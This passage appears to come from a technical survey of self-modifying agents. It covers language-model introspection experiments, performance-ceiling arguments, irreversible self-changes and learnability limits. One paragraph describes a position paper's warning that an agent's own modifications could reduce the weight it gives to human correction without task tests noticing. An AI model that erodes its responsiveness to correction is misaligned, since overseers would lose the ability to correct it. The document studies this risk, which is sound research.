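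An agent that changes itself only by random mutation lacks directedness, so the theorem does not apply to it. Suppose that every hour the tracking agent overwrites one random character of its source with another random character. As long as it keeps running, it might eventually reach any text of the same length without a self-description. But it cannot make a *prescribed* edit. If the source has 1,000 characters and the alphabet has 100, a particular one-character edit comes up on average once in 100,000 attempts, and the other attempts may well break the program first.

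In a more practical case, the agent receives its own source file. It needs no quine because the file system supplies the text, and it can edit the file however it likes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat this as a failure of self-containment and conclude that such an agent still depends on outside help. That conclusion depends on the system boundary. If the boundary includes the disk and the operating system, the file no longer comes from outside. But the system's source then includes the operating system too, so a file with only the agent's code no longer describes the whole system.

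A more serious weakness is the assumption that every modification produces a complete new text, which then replaces the old one. Many programs change themselves in place. A machine-code program can overwrite one memory cell and keep running, and for the edit that changes nothing, it doesn't have to do anything. It never has to write out the rest of its source, so the first step of the proof fails.

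The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than its name suggests. It applies to self-contained agents that write out their successors whole, whereas today's coding agents read their code from a file. Nor does improvement require the ability to make every possible edit, since IDBD can improve the tracking agent by adjusting one number blindly. (The same paper also proves results on undecidability and on equivalence with the Gödel machine, a design that changes itself only after proving the change useful.)

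### What language models can report about their own states

A language model normally receives text but no readable copy of its activations or weights. It can still answer questions about itself because its training text describes language models, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it can observe its own workings. People's accounts of themselves are also unreliable. Koch cites a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants gave reasons for choices they had not made.

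In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could learn from its behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records did not contain. Singh and colleagues point out that it could have run its normal computation on the hypothetical case and reported the result. That result would be privileged information, but producing it would not require any representation of how the model works.

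In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues got a less favourable result when they tested models on judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report.

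These experiments compared outputs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed the activations directly, in work from 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure, called concept injection:

1. Record a model's activations when someone asks it about a word such as "dust", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept.
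2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the concept's numbers to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the concept, and reports the injection *before* mentioning the word.

The order matters because a model that has just written an irrelevant word could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Some of the failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer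 yes to unrelated questions.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's earlier outputs, and the model must internally represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. The second condition resembles half of Maes's requirement, and injection tests it well. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth directly.

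Two groups repeated the experiment on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and focused on a smaller model, Gemma3-27B. It also measured the effect of removing an activation pattern that accompanies refusals. The ranges below run from the worst layer to the best. Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent answers.

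| Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models detected injected concepts much more often than they named them correctly. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When a model does name the concept correctly, this may be because the injection makes it more likely to say the word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports this separation by tracing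 detection and naming to largely different parts of the network.

There are also reasons to discount the detection rates somewhat. At one of the better settings, Qwen under injection said in 29 per cent of its coherent answers that it felt it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16.3 per cent of the time. It detected injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even with no false alarms in 30 trials, the actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 10 per cent.

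Singh and colleagues tested whether such models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they only had to distinguish injections from normal trials, but both frequently labelled the manipulated prompts as injections. Even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation, they could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections.

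A general alarm would explain these results. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend causally on the activations, but nothing in the rule would represent them as the system's own states. Such an alarm is still a limited form of introspective access. It would be little help in directing a modification, because it does not indicate which part of the network to change. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents its own experiments more favourably, as evidence that models process information about their internal state before deciding how to report it.

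Smaller models may report even less. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Ferrara measured the probability that an altered run scores higher than an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models' reports scored about 0.5007. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, identified the altered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task scored nearly 1 on the same measure as the reports.

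Koch's distinction between internal and external access fits these results closely. An outsider could read the information from the activations, but it was missing from the models' answers. In one model, the stated confidence carried some of the signal (a score of 0.647), although the yes-or-no answer never varied. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar gap in other open models, whose output probabilities shifted after an injection even though they denied it in their written answers. A model's failure to report a state therefore does not show that the state has no effect on its outputs.

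High accuracy can also mislead. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered the model's activations for one of them, and asked it which one. When they made a strong alteration at the first layer, the model chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. When they made an equally strong alteration six layers later, it chose correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time. A linear probe reached 99.1 per cent accuracy for the first-layer alteration, and 37.2 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

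This kind of alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can find it without any general ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues add that the probe's success does not show that the model uses the same trace. Their model had no post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that models without it could not tell injected trials from normal ones. The tasks differ, since a general tendency to answer yes does not affect a choice among nine sentences.

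### A coding agent's view of its scaffold and its weights

A language-model agent that rewrites its own code can see some parts of itself much better than others. Its scaffold is text, so it can search the files and read the prompt that instructs it and the function that calls the model. In principle, it can read all of the scaffold except files that someone has put out of its reach. If it changes a line because of what it has read, the change is reflexive in Koch's sense.

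The weights are another matter. Many agents call a model that runs on a company's servers, so the weights are not on any disk they can read. Even an agent with the file would have trouble using it. Gemma3-27B has about 27 billion weights. If each took up only one token, the unit of text that a model reads, a context window of a million tokens would hold about one weight in 27,000. The numbers would not explain themselves either, because what one weight does depends on a great many others. (Some experimental networks do take their own weights as input, but they are much smaller.)

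Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also note that Kleene's theorem applies directly to the scaffold, which is ordinary code. But an agent that rewrites only its scaffold has a partial description of itself if the model also counts as part of the agent. They find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights.

An agent with its weights on disk could inspect itself indirectly by writing a program to run the model, record the activations and train a probe like Ferrara's, then reading the results as text. If the agent's boundary included the probe, a designer's outside access would become the agent's introspective access. The agent would still see only what the probe measured.

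An agent that can see its entire scaffold still can't see much of what determines its behavior. Suppose it adds an instruction to its prompt to check every answer twice. It can read the instruction, but the effect depends on how the model responds, which depends on weights the agent cannot read. The agent can ask the model to predict the effect, but the experiments above give little reason to rely on the answer. Running the new version on some tasks and measuring the result is more reliable.

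## Why making a part modifiable cannot lower the performance ceiling

Letting an agent modify more of itself should not lower the best performance it can reach. Schaul argues this in one sentence and concludes that a fully self-referential agent has, in principle, the highest ceiling. However, a coding agent that cannot predict the effects of its own edits may well make itself worse, and a wider scope gives it more parts to damage.

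### Schaul's argument, premise by premise

The argument is about asymptotic performance, the level that an agent approaches when it has unlimited time to learn. It has three premises:

1. An agent's fixed parts cap its asymptotic performance. However long a tracking agent with a step size α of 0.1 runs, it cannot do better than an α of 0.1 allows.
2. When a programmer makes a fixed part modifiable, the part can still take its old value. An agent that can set α anywhere between 0 and 1 can set it to 0.1.
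3. With the part at its old value, the agent performs as well as it did before.

It follows that the best case of the more flexible agent is at least as good as the best case of the less flexible one. Let $x$ stand for the settings of the parts that the agent could already change, $z$ for the setting of the newly modifiable part, and $z_0$ for that part's old value. If $J(x, z)$ is the agent's performance by the observer's measure, then

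$$\max_{x \in X} J(x, z_0) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X,\ z \in Z} J(x, z) \qquad \text{whenever } z_0 \in Z$$

Every combination on the left also appears on the right, so the maximum on the right cannot be smaller. Similarly, adding runners to a race cannot make the winning time slower, as long as the original runners run just as they would have otherwise. That condition corresponds to the third premise, which causes most of the argument's problems.

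The inequality shows that unfreezing a part cannot lower the ceiling, though the ceiling may well stay the same. Schaul's statement that unfreezing "can only increase" the ceiling is therefore stronger than the inequality supports. The inequality also requires the same $J$ on both sides. An agent that rewrites its own error measure does not change $J$, which is the observer's measure, so the argument still applies to it.

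Wang and colleagues' polynomial learner shows how a reset works when a change adds something new. Raising the polynomial's degree adds a coefficient, and setting that coefficient to zero recovers every polynomial the learner could represent before.

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to the optimizers that train neural networks. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The momentum method adds a multiple of the previous step. Setting that multiple to zero gives plain gradient descent, so momentum at its best setting cannot do worse. Adam, a more elaborate optimizer, can only approximate momentum. The error shrinks to zero as one of Adam's settings, ε, grows without limit, but no single setting reproduces momentum exactly. The argument still holds if the ceiling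 is defined as a least upper bound instead of a maximum, meaning a level that the agent can approach arbitrarily closely.

The argument applies only when one agent can do everything the other can. It therefore doesn't establish whether the tuner, which changes α, has a higher ceiling than the builder, which adds or removes a slope. It does imply that an agent with both abilities has a ceiling at least as high as either. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found no clear winner in experiments with three general optimizers, none of which includes another as a special case.

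### The error of the tracking agent

The tracking agent is simple enough for an exact calculation of its ceiling. Suppose that the observation noise has variance 1 and that the number drifts at each step by a random amount with variance 0.5. (For a quantity that averages zero, the variance is its average square.) Let $e_t$ be the gap between the true number and the estimate just before observation $t$ arrives, $v_t$ the noise in that observation, and $d_t$ the drift that follows. The update closes a fraction α of the apparent gap, which includes the noise, and then the number moves:

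$$e_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,e_t - \alpha v_t + d_t$$

*Interpretable Gradient Descent for Kalman Gain* (2025) gives the equivalent recursion for a Kalman filter with any fixed gain. A Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, and its gain is the step size.

The old gap, the noise and the drift are independent, so their variances add once each is multiplied by the square of its coefficient. In the long run the variance of the gap, $E$, is the same from one step to the next:

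$$E = (1-\alpha)^2 E + \alpha^2 + 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E = \frac{\alpha^2 + 0.5}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

The $\alpha^2$ in the numerator comes from the noise and the 0.5 from the drift, so the error splits into two parts:

| Step size α | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
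| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The minimum is at exactly 0.5, where the derivative of $E$ is zero. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives a condition that confirms this. The best gain equals the prediction error divided by the sum of the prediction error and the noise variance, which here is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

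If the programmer had frozen α at 0.1, making it modifiable therefore lowers the best attainable error from 2.68 to 1.00. If the programmer had frozen it at 0.5, the best attainable error is 1.00 either way.

The two agents tie only while the conditions stay the same. If the drift variance falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the best α becomes 0.2, with an error of 0.25, while an agent fixed at α = 0.5 has an error of 0.40. If the environment is likely to change, it may be worth making a part modifiable even when a programmer has set it perfectly for the current environment.

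Adding options can also leave the maximum unchanged where people expect a gain. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) conjectured that picking the best answer from several coding agents could beat the best single agent. Lean, a proof-checking program, found a counterexample in which two agents each reach one answer that the other cannot, but the two answers are equally good, so having both to choose from does not raise the maximum.

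### Three meanings of "ceiling"

So far "ceiling" has meant the performance ceiling, the best performance over all settings of the modifiable parts, including settings the agent could never find. People also use the word for the best performance the agent can reach through some sequence of its own changes (the reachable ceiling), and for the performance a given procedure achieves on average (its expected result).

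An agent may be unable to reach its performance ceiling by modifying itself. Suppose a tracking agent starts with an α of 0.4, and every thousand steps it may double α, halve it, or leave it alone. The ceiling corresponds to an error of 1.00, which the agent would have at α = 0.5, because the ceiling takes into account every possible value of a modifiable part. But doubling and halving 0.4 never gives 0.5, and the best value the agent can reach is the 0.4 it started with, which gives an error of 1.03.

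Now suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to double or halve α, and leaves α alone when the result would fall outside the range from 0.1 to 0.8. In the long run, α spends equal time at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent's average error is 1.60.

| | Squared error |
|---|---|
| α frozen at 0.4 | 1.03 |
| Modifiable α, best value that exists | 1.00 |
| Modifiable α, best value within reach | 1.03 |
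| Modifiable α, average under coin tosses | 1.60 |

Schaul's argument holds for the performance ceiling. It also holds for the reachable ceiling if the agent starts from the old value and can always choose to change nothing, because it can then keep that value throughout. Without that option, the argument can fail. For example, if the agent must double or halve α every thousand steps, the best it can do is alternate between 0.4 and 0.8. Its average error is then 1.11, which is worse than if α were frozen.

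The argument does not establish whether making a part modifiable will raise or lower the expected result. The coin-tossing agent does worse than one frozen at 0.4 and much better than one frozen at 0.1. Schaul acknowledges this limitation in a brief aside about learning dynamics interfering.

An acceptance rule can lower the reachable ceiling further. Suppose the agent may propose any α but keeps a new value only if it lowers the measured error by at least 5 per cent. The agent measures its error against the observations, which adds the noise variance of 1 to every figure. Moving α from 0.4 to the best value, 0.5, would lower the measured error from 2.03 to 2.00, or about 1.5 per cent, so the agent would reject the change.

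*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for agents that revise their harness (scaffold). The acceptance rule must protect the agent's performance on tasks it can already do, and it counts the largest change it allows on those tasks as a possible loss. Evaluation errors lower the ceiling further. Once an agent reaches the ceiling, the rule cannot validate any more improvements, even if a better harness exists. A rule that estimates each candidate's actual losses on the old tasks may still validate one.

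For language-model agents, it matters which ceiling is meant. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an agent with frozen weights can extend its abilities by rewriting its scaffold. For example, it can write a script for isolating tests and use it to check patches it could not check before. They also say that the frozen weights impose an ultimate limit on every scaffold the model can construct, but they call this an assumption rather than a theorem. They have proposed an experiment on scaffold growth but have not run it.

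If an agent can rewrite its scaffold but its model's weights are frozen, its reachable ceiling is the best performance it can get from scaffolds the model can write. The performance ceiling over all scaffolds could be much higher, because a scaffold is ordinary code and, with enough computing power, could contain a program that solves the task without consulting the model. Frozen weights limit such an agent largely because the model has to come up with the scaffold.

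### The cost of being modifiable

The third premise requires that resetting a part restores the whole old agent, including its time, memory and data. This can fail if the machinery for changing the part uses up resources. Schaul's paper avoids this problem by assuming that resources are not a bottleneck.

Suppose the machinery that tunes α uses every second observation for its trials, leaving only the other half for the estimate. The number now drifts twice between updates, with a total variance of 1. The formula for $E$, with 1 in place of 0.5, gives the error just before a usable observation. The best α is about 0.618, which gives an error of about 1.618. One step earlier, just before the observation used for tuning, the number has drifted once less and the error is 1.118. The average error over the two steps is about 1.37.

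An agent with α frozen at 0.5 and every observation available has an error of 1.00, so the tunable agent is worse even at its best setting. Resetting the tunable agent's α to 0.5 still leaves an average error of about 1.42, because half the observations are gone.

Whether the tuning machinery helps depends on how bad the frozen value of α was. The tunable agent's 1.37 is about half the 2.68 of an agent with α frozen at 0.1, and it beats any agent with α frozen below about 0.23 or above about 0.93. If the agent can also switch off the tuning machinery and get its observations back, one of its settings is identical to the old agent, and the argument holds again.

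*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives the general condition. It separates the decision rules a system could follow in principle from those it can carry out within a given budget of time, memory or money. At the same budget, a new system does at least as well as the old one on every task with bounded losses if and only if it can still carry out every rule the old one could. Random mixtures of a system's rules, and the limits of such mixtures, count as rules it can carry out. Schaul's argument, with a budget added, shows that keeping the old rules is enough. The stronger direction is that if the new system has lost even one old rule and cannot make up for it by mixing others, it does worse on some task.

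Liu illustrates the danger with the task of reporting whether two random bits differ. The old system sees only the first bit, so it can be right at most half the time, and within its budget it always answers "no". The new system sees both bits and could in principle always be right. Within the same budget, however, it can only carry out the opposite of the correct rule, so it is always wrong. The example is artificial, but it shows that the accuracy ceiling can rise to 100% while accuracy at the same budget falls to zero.

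Experiments on optimizers give some idea of how often a more flexible system wins when the search for good settings has a limited budget, although in these experiments researchers tune the settings and the optimizers do not modify themselves. Choi and colleagues ran between 10 and 100 trials per task and found that a more general optimizer never did worse than its special cases, within the margin of error. On one image task all the optimizers performed about equally, and on one language task Adam needed only 60 per cent as many steps as momentum to reach the target.

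In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) compared two versions of Adam, one with only the learning rate (the optimizer's step size) adjustable and one with all four main settings adjustable. On the classification tasks, the restricted version did better on average for budgets of up to 16 trials. The flexible version overtook it on some tasks at larger budgets, but across all nine tasks it still trailed by 2 to 3 per cent at the largest budgets.

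The main difference seems to be how much the researchers knew before they started counting trials. Choi and colleagues chose the range of settings to search separately for each task, after preliminary experiments, while Teja S and colleagues used the same distributions of settings for every task. A designer deciding whether to make a part modifiable therefore needs to consider how much the agent will know about where to look for good settings, as well as how good the best setting is.

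### Memory that does the work of self-modification

If making more parts modifiable never lowers the performance ceiling, an agent that can modify every part should have the highest ceiling. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that an agent with many fixed parts can sometimes match that ceiling.

They compare two kinds of neural network. A network with memory has weights θ that stay fixed while it runs, and a memory $h$ that changes at every step. A self-referential network has no fixed weights, because all of its variables φ, including the weights, are open to change by the network itself. With $x_t$ for the input and $y_t$ for the output, the two work as follows:

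$$(h_{t+1},\, y_t) = f_\theta(h_t, x_t) \qquad\qquad (\phi_{t+1},\, y_t) = g_{\phi_t}(x_t)$$

The proof sketch constructs a network with memory that emulates a given self-referential network:

1. Give the emulator enough memory to hold all the variables φ, and start with the initial values $\phi_0$ in that memory.
2. Choose the fixed weights θ so that at each step the emulator reads $\phi_t$ from memory and computes what the self-referential network would have computed from $\phi_t$ and the input, namely the output $y_t$ and the new variables $\phi_{t+1}$.
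3. Have the emulator store $\phi_{t+1}$ in memory for the next step.

Both start from the same variables and apply the same computation at every step, so they give the same outputs for any sequence of inputs.

The converse is easier to show. A self-referential network can update some of its variables with the identity function, which returns its input. Those variables then act as the fixed weights, and the rest serve as memory. As with Schaul's reset, the more flexible network can reproduce the less flexible one by leaving some of its parts unchanged.

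So the two kinds of network can represent the same functions, and they have the same performance ceiling when only their outputs are scored. This is consistent with the premise that fixed structure caps performance, because the emulator's fixed weights act much like the Python interpreter, which stays the same while it runs any program it is given. A fixed part of that kind limits the agent far less than a fixed α does.

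The equivalence has conditions, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber sum up as "sufficiently rich parameterizations". The emulator may have to be very large. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights, so an emulator needs at least 10,000 memory values to store them at the same precision. If the emulator is an ordinary recurrent network, with every memory unit connected to every other, it has 100 million weights of its own. The proof also covers only a single unbroken run. If the emulator's memory resets between episodes, it loses its simulated weight changes, while a self-referential network that keeps its weights retains the real ones.

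In *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) tested networks of realistic size on simple pattern-recognition tasks. One task was parity, which means determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Another was recognising sequences made up of an even number of a's. The table gives accuracy on sequences longer than any in training. In the linear Transformer and the two DeltaNets, weights that stay fixed after training compute changes to a second set of weights.

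| Network | What changes while it runs | Parity | Even number of a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Transformer | second set of weights | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeltaNet | second set of weights | 11.8% | 0% |
| DeltaNet that receives its last output as input | second set of weights | 100% | 100% |
| Self-referential network | all weights in the self-referential layers | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | memory only | 100% | 100% |

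Making all the weights of the DeltaNet's layers modifiable took it from failure to a perfect score, but so did feeding its last output back in while keeping the first set of weights fixed. The LSTM did just as well without changing any weights while it ran. Self-reference was therefore one of several ways to overcome the limitation on these tasks. A perfect score in the table proves that a good setting exists, but a low score is weaker evidence about the ceiling because training may only have failed to find such a setting. For sequences of a's, Irie and colleagues also show that an existing impossibility proof carries over to a slightly different version of the linear Transformer.

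Full self-reference therefore has the highest ceiling only in a weak sense. With the same base and no extra overhead, no agent with a narrower scope can have a higher ceiling, but an agent with a fixed, general-purpose core and enough memory may have an equally high one. A designer needs some other reason to prefer the self-referential agent, such as a smaller network or easier training.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber also point out that something has to choose the emulator's fixed weights. Usually an outside optimizer does this during training, and it can set the starting values of a self-referential network just as well. Without an outside optimizer, any variable the network cannot change keeps whatever value it started with. They allow that a lucky set of random fixed weights might still let the network learn anything it needs to, but they did not test this.

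## How actual performance can fall when more is modifiable

Schaul qualifies the argument about ceilings by noting that learning dynamics may get in the way. Learning dynamics are the changes an agent actually makes, out of all those it could make, and the order in which it makes them. These changes can leave the agent with worse settings than it started with, and sometimes they also destroy its means of getting back.

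### Changes that an agent cannot undo

Suppose the tracking agent runs IDBD with a meta step size that is far too large. Its step size α is at 0.5, the best value for the noise and drift assumed earlier, and its squared error is 1.00. The noise then happens to alternate in sign for a few observations, and IDBD cuts α to 0.01, as it would if the estimate were overshooting. The estimate now moves only a hundredth of the way towards each observation, and by the earlier error formula its long-run squared error is about 25. An agent with α fixed at 0.1, a poor setting, does better, with an error of 2.68.

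The damage is temporary as long as IDBD keeps working. The estimate soon lags behind the drifting number, and IDBD raises α again. But suppose the agent can also change the meta step size, and sets it to zero just after the bad cut. IDBD multiplies every adjustment by the meta step size, so α stays at 0.01. If the rule that changes the meta step size also multiplies by the current value, the meta step size stays at zero too. A setting with an error of 1.00 still exists, so the performance ceiling hasn't moved, but the lowest error the agent can now reach is 25. A backup copy of the old settings would help only if a working part of the agent checked its performance and loaded the copy.

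Something similar happens in evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions with random mutations and keep the better ones. In self-adaptive versions, each candidate carries its own mutation rate, which can mutate as well. According to *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (2024), these rates often decay to zero, and the search stops too early. Most random changes to a good candidate make it worse, so a candidate with a low rate has better offspring in the next generation, even though the low rate leads to missed improvements later.

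*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) evolved models that copy their own weights. It started 100 populations from each of four ancestors, which differed only in mutation rate, and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out because most mutations broke the ability to copy. Other populations froze, meaning their members became perfect copiers and stopped changing. The paper then tested giving a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent, and all 80 new populations died out.

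A modifiable mutation rate does not always fall to zero. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* describes a simulation in which the target of evolution kept changing. The average mutation rate fell quickly from 0.5 but then stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 over ten million births. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) constructs a problem that needs a high rate in one region and a low rate in another. Self-adaptation succeeds on this problem, while the fixed and randomly mixed rates the paper considers fail. The danger of the rate falling too low seems greatest when selection rewards immediate results and the environment does not consistently favor further change.

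An agent's own changes can also shrink the weight it gives to human correction towards zero. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* warns that corrections could lose their effect, and this is one way that could happen. Tests of the task alone would not reveal it. The paper compares the problem to loss of plasticity, in which deep networks gradually lose their ability to learn from new data even though their learning rule stays the same. It is a position paper and does not claim to have found the effect in deployed systems.

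### How much data a learner needs

An agent can also get worse through changes that all looked well justified, because it has only limited data to judge them by. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is about this danger and relies on two ideas from learning theory, both about a learner that picks one predictor from a family.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a family is. It is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. In the earlier example, a learner classifies points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once. It can produce all four labellings of two points, but it cannot label three successive points plus, minus, plus, because that requires two sign changes. Its VC dimension is therefore 2. In general, a polynomial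 of degree $d$ changes sign at most $d$ times, and the VC dimension is $d+1$.

The other idea is PAC learnability, short for "probably approximately correct". A predictor's true error, or risk, is its error rate on new data from the same source. A family is PAC learnable if some number of examples is enough for the learner to come within ε of the lowest true error in the family, with probability at least 1 − δ, however small we choose ε and δ. The guarantee is distribution-free if the same number is enough for every possible source of data. For a family of VC dimension $K$, the number of examples needed is roughly

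$$m \approx \frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 500 examples for polynomials of degree 1 and about 10,000 for polynomials of degree 99.

### When every rise in degree looks useful

Suppose the correct class is plus for points above zero and minus for points below, but noise flips 10 per cent of the labels. The learner has 20 evenly spaced examples. Two of them have flipped labels, well away from zero, from the ends and from each other. A polynomial of degree 1 gets those two examples wrong. Correcting each of them takes two extra sign changes, one on either side, so the agent can lower its measured error by raising the degree to 3 and then to 5. If the sign changes fall halfway between neighbouring examples, each correction misclassifies 5 per cent of the range, and the errors are as follows:

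| Degree | Error on the 20 examples | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 0% | 18% |

More data would not help an agent that keeps raising the degree. With 40 examples and four flipped labels, it would need degree 9 for a perfect fit. It would misclassify twice as many stretches, each half as wide, so its true error would still be 18 per cent. An agent that stayed at degree 1 would remain at 10 per cent.

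The agents that Wang and colleagues consider make a change only if they can formally prove that it immediately raises their utility. They compute this utility from finite data, so the agent in the table could have proved that both of its changes raised it. For their strongest negative result, the researchers also assume that the utility includes a small bonus for flexibility, which gives the agent a reason to keep raising the degree forever, even after the fit is perfect.

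### The reachable family

At any moment the polynomial learner has a finite degree, and so a finite VC dimension. Wang and colleagues argue that the relevant family is the larger reachable family, which contains every predictor in every family that the agent's own changes could lead to. Their theorem is that distribution-free PAC learnability survives self-modification if and only if the reachable family has finite VC dimension. This condition fails if the agent can raise the degree without limit.

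Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. An agent could always consist of one fixed prediction rule but be able to replace it with any other. Every version would have a VC dimension of zero, because a single rule cannot give even one point both labels, but the family of all the rules has infinite VC dimension. An early version of the paper, titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, stated the condition for the separate families. The current version states it for their union and warns that a limit on each family does not imply a limit on the union.

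The proof has two directions:

1. If the reachable family has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the measured error of *every* predictor in it is close to its true error. That includes whichever predictor the agent ends up with, by whatever route.
2. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples $m$ there are $2m$ points that the family can label in every way. Let the data come from those points, with labels fixed by coin tosses. The learner sees at most half of the points, and their labels carry no information about the rest. It can expect to misclassify half of the unseen points, or at least a quarter of the total, although some predictor in the family gets them all right.

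Most of the five components in the scheme described earlier matter to the theorem only through the predictors they make reachable. A better optimizer cannot restore the guarantee if the family of reachable predictors is too large. The substrate is a partial exception, because an agent can lose the guarantee by moving to a machine with too little memory. For example, a threshold among the whole numbers is easy to learn, with a VC dimension of 1, but a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot distinguish all the possible thresholds.

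### Two gates for each change

To stay on the safe side of the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two gates. The agent keeps separate validation data that it does not train on. It accepts a change only if the change passes both:

- **Validation gate:** the error on the validation data must fall by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$.
- **Capacity gate:** the new family must lie inside a reference family whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and which the designers fixed before anyone looked at the validation data.

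Here, with high probability, the gap between measured and true error is at most $\varepsilon_V$ for every member of the reference family. The old version may look worse than it is by up to $\varepsilon_V$, and the new version may look better than it is by the same amount, so the measured gain can exceed the true gain by up to $2\varepsilon_V$. The extra margin $\tau$ remains as real gain. Because the bound covers the whole family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of changes.

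Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the agent can accept:

$$\text{accepted changes} \;\le\; \frac{R(h_0) - R^*}{\tau}$$

$R(h_0)$ is the true error of the first predictor, and $R^*$ is the lowest true error in the reference family. An agent that starts with an error of 0.30 can accept at most ten changes if the lowest possible error is 0.10 and the margin is 0.02.

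In practice it may accept far fewer. Suppose $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.03, so that the measured error has to fall by 0.08. The measured gain may be off by up to 0.06 in either direction, so a change with a real gain below 0.02 will not pass, and one with a real gain of 0.14 or more will. Between those figures, the result depends on the measurement error. The rule guarantees that the final predictor is nearly the best in the family where the agent stopped, but not that the agent finds the best predictor in the reference family. In simulations in the early version of the paper, agents with the two gates accepted a few changes and then levelled off, while agents without them kept changing and did worse on new data.

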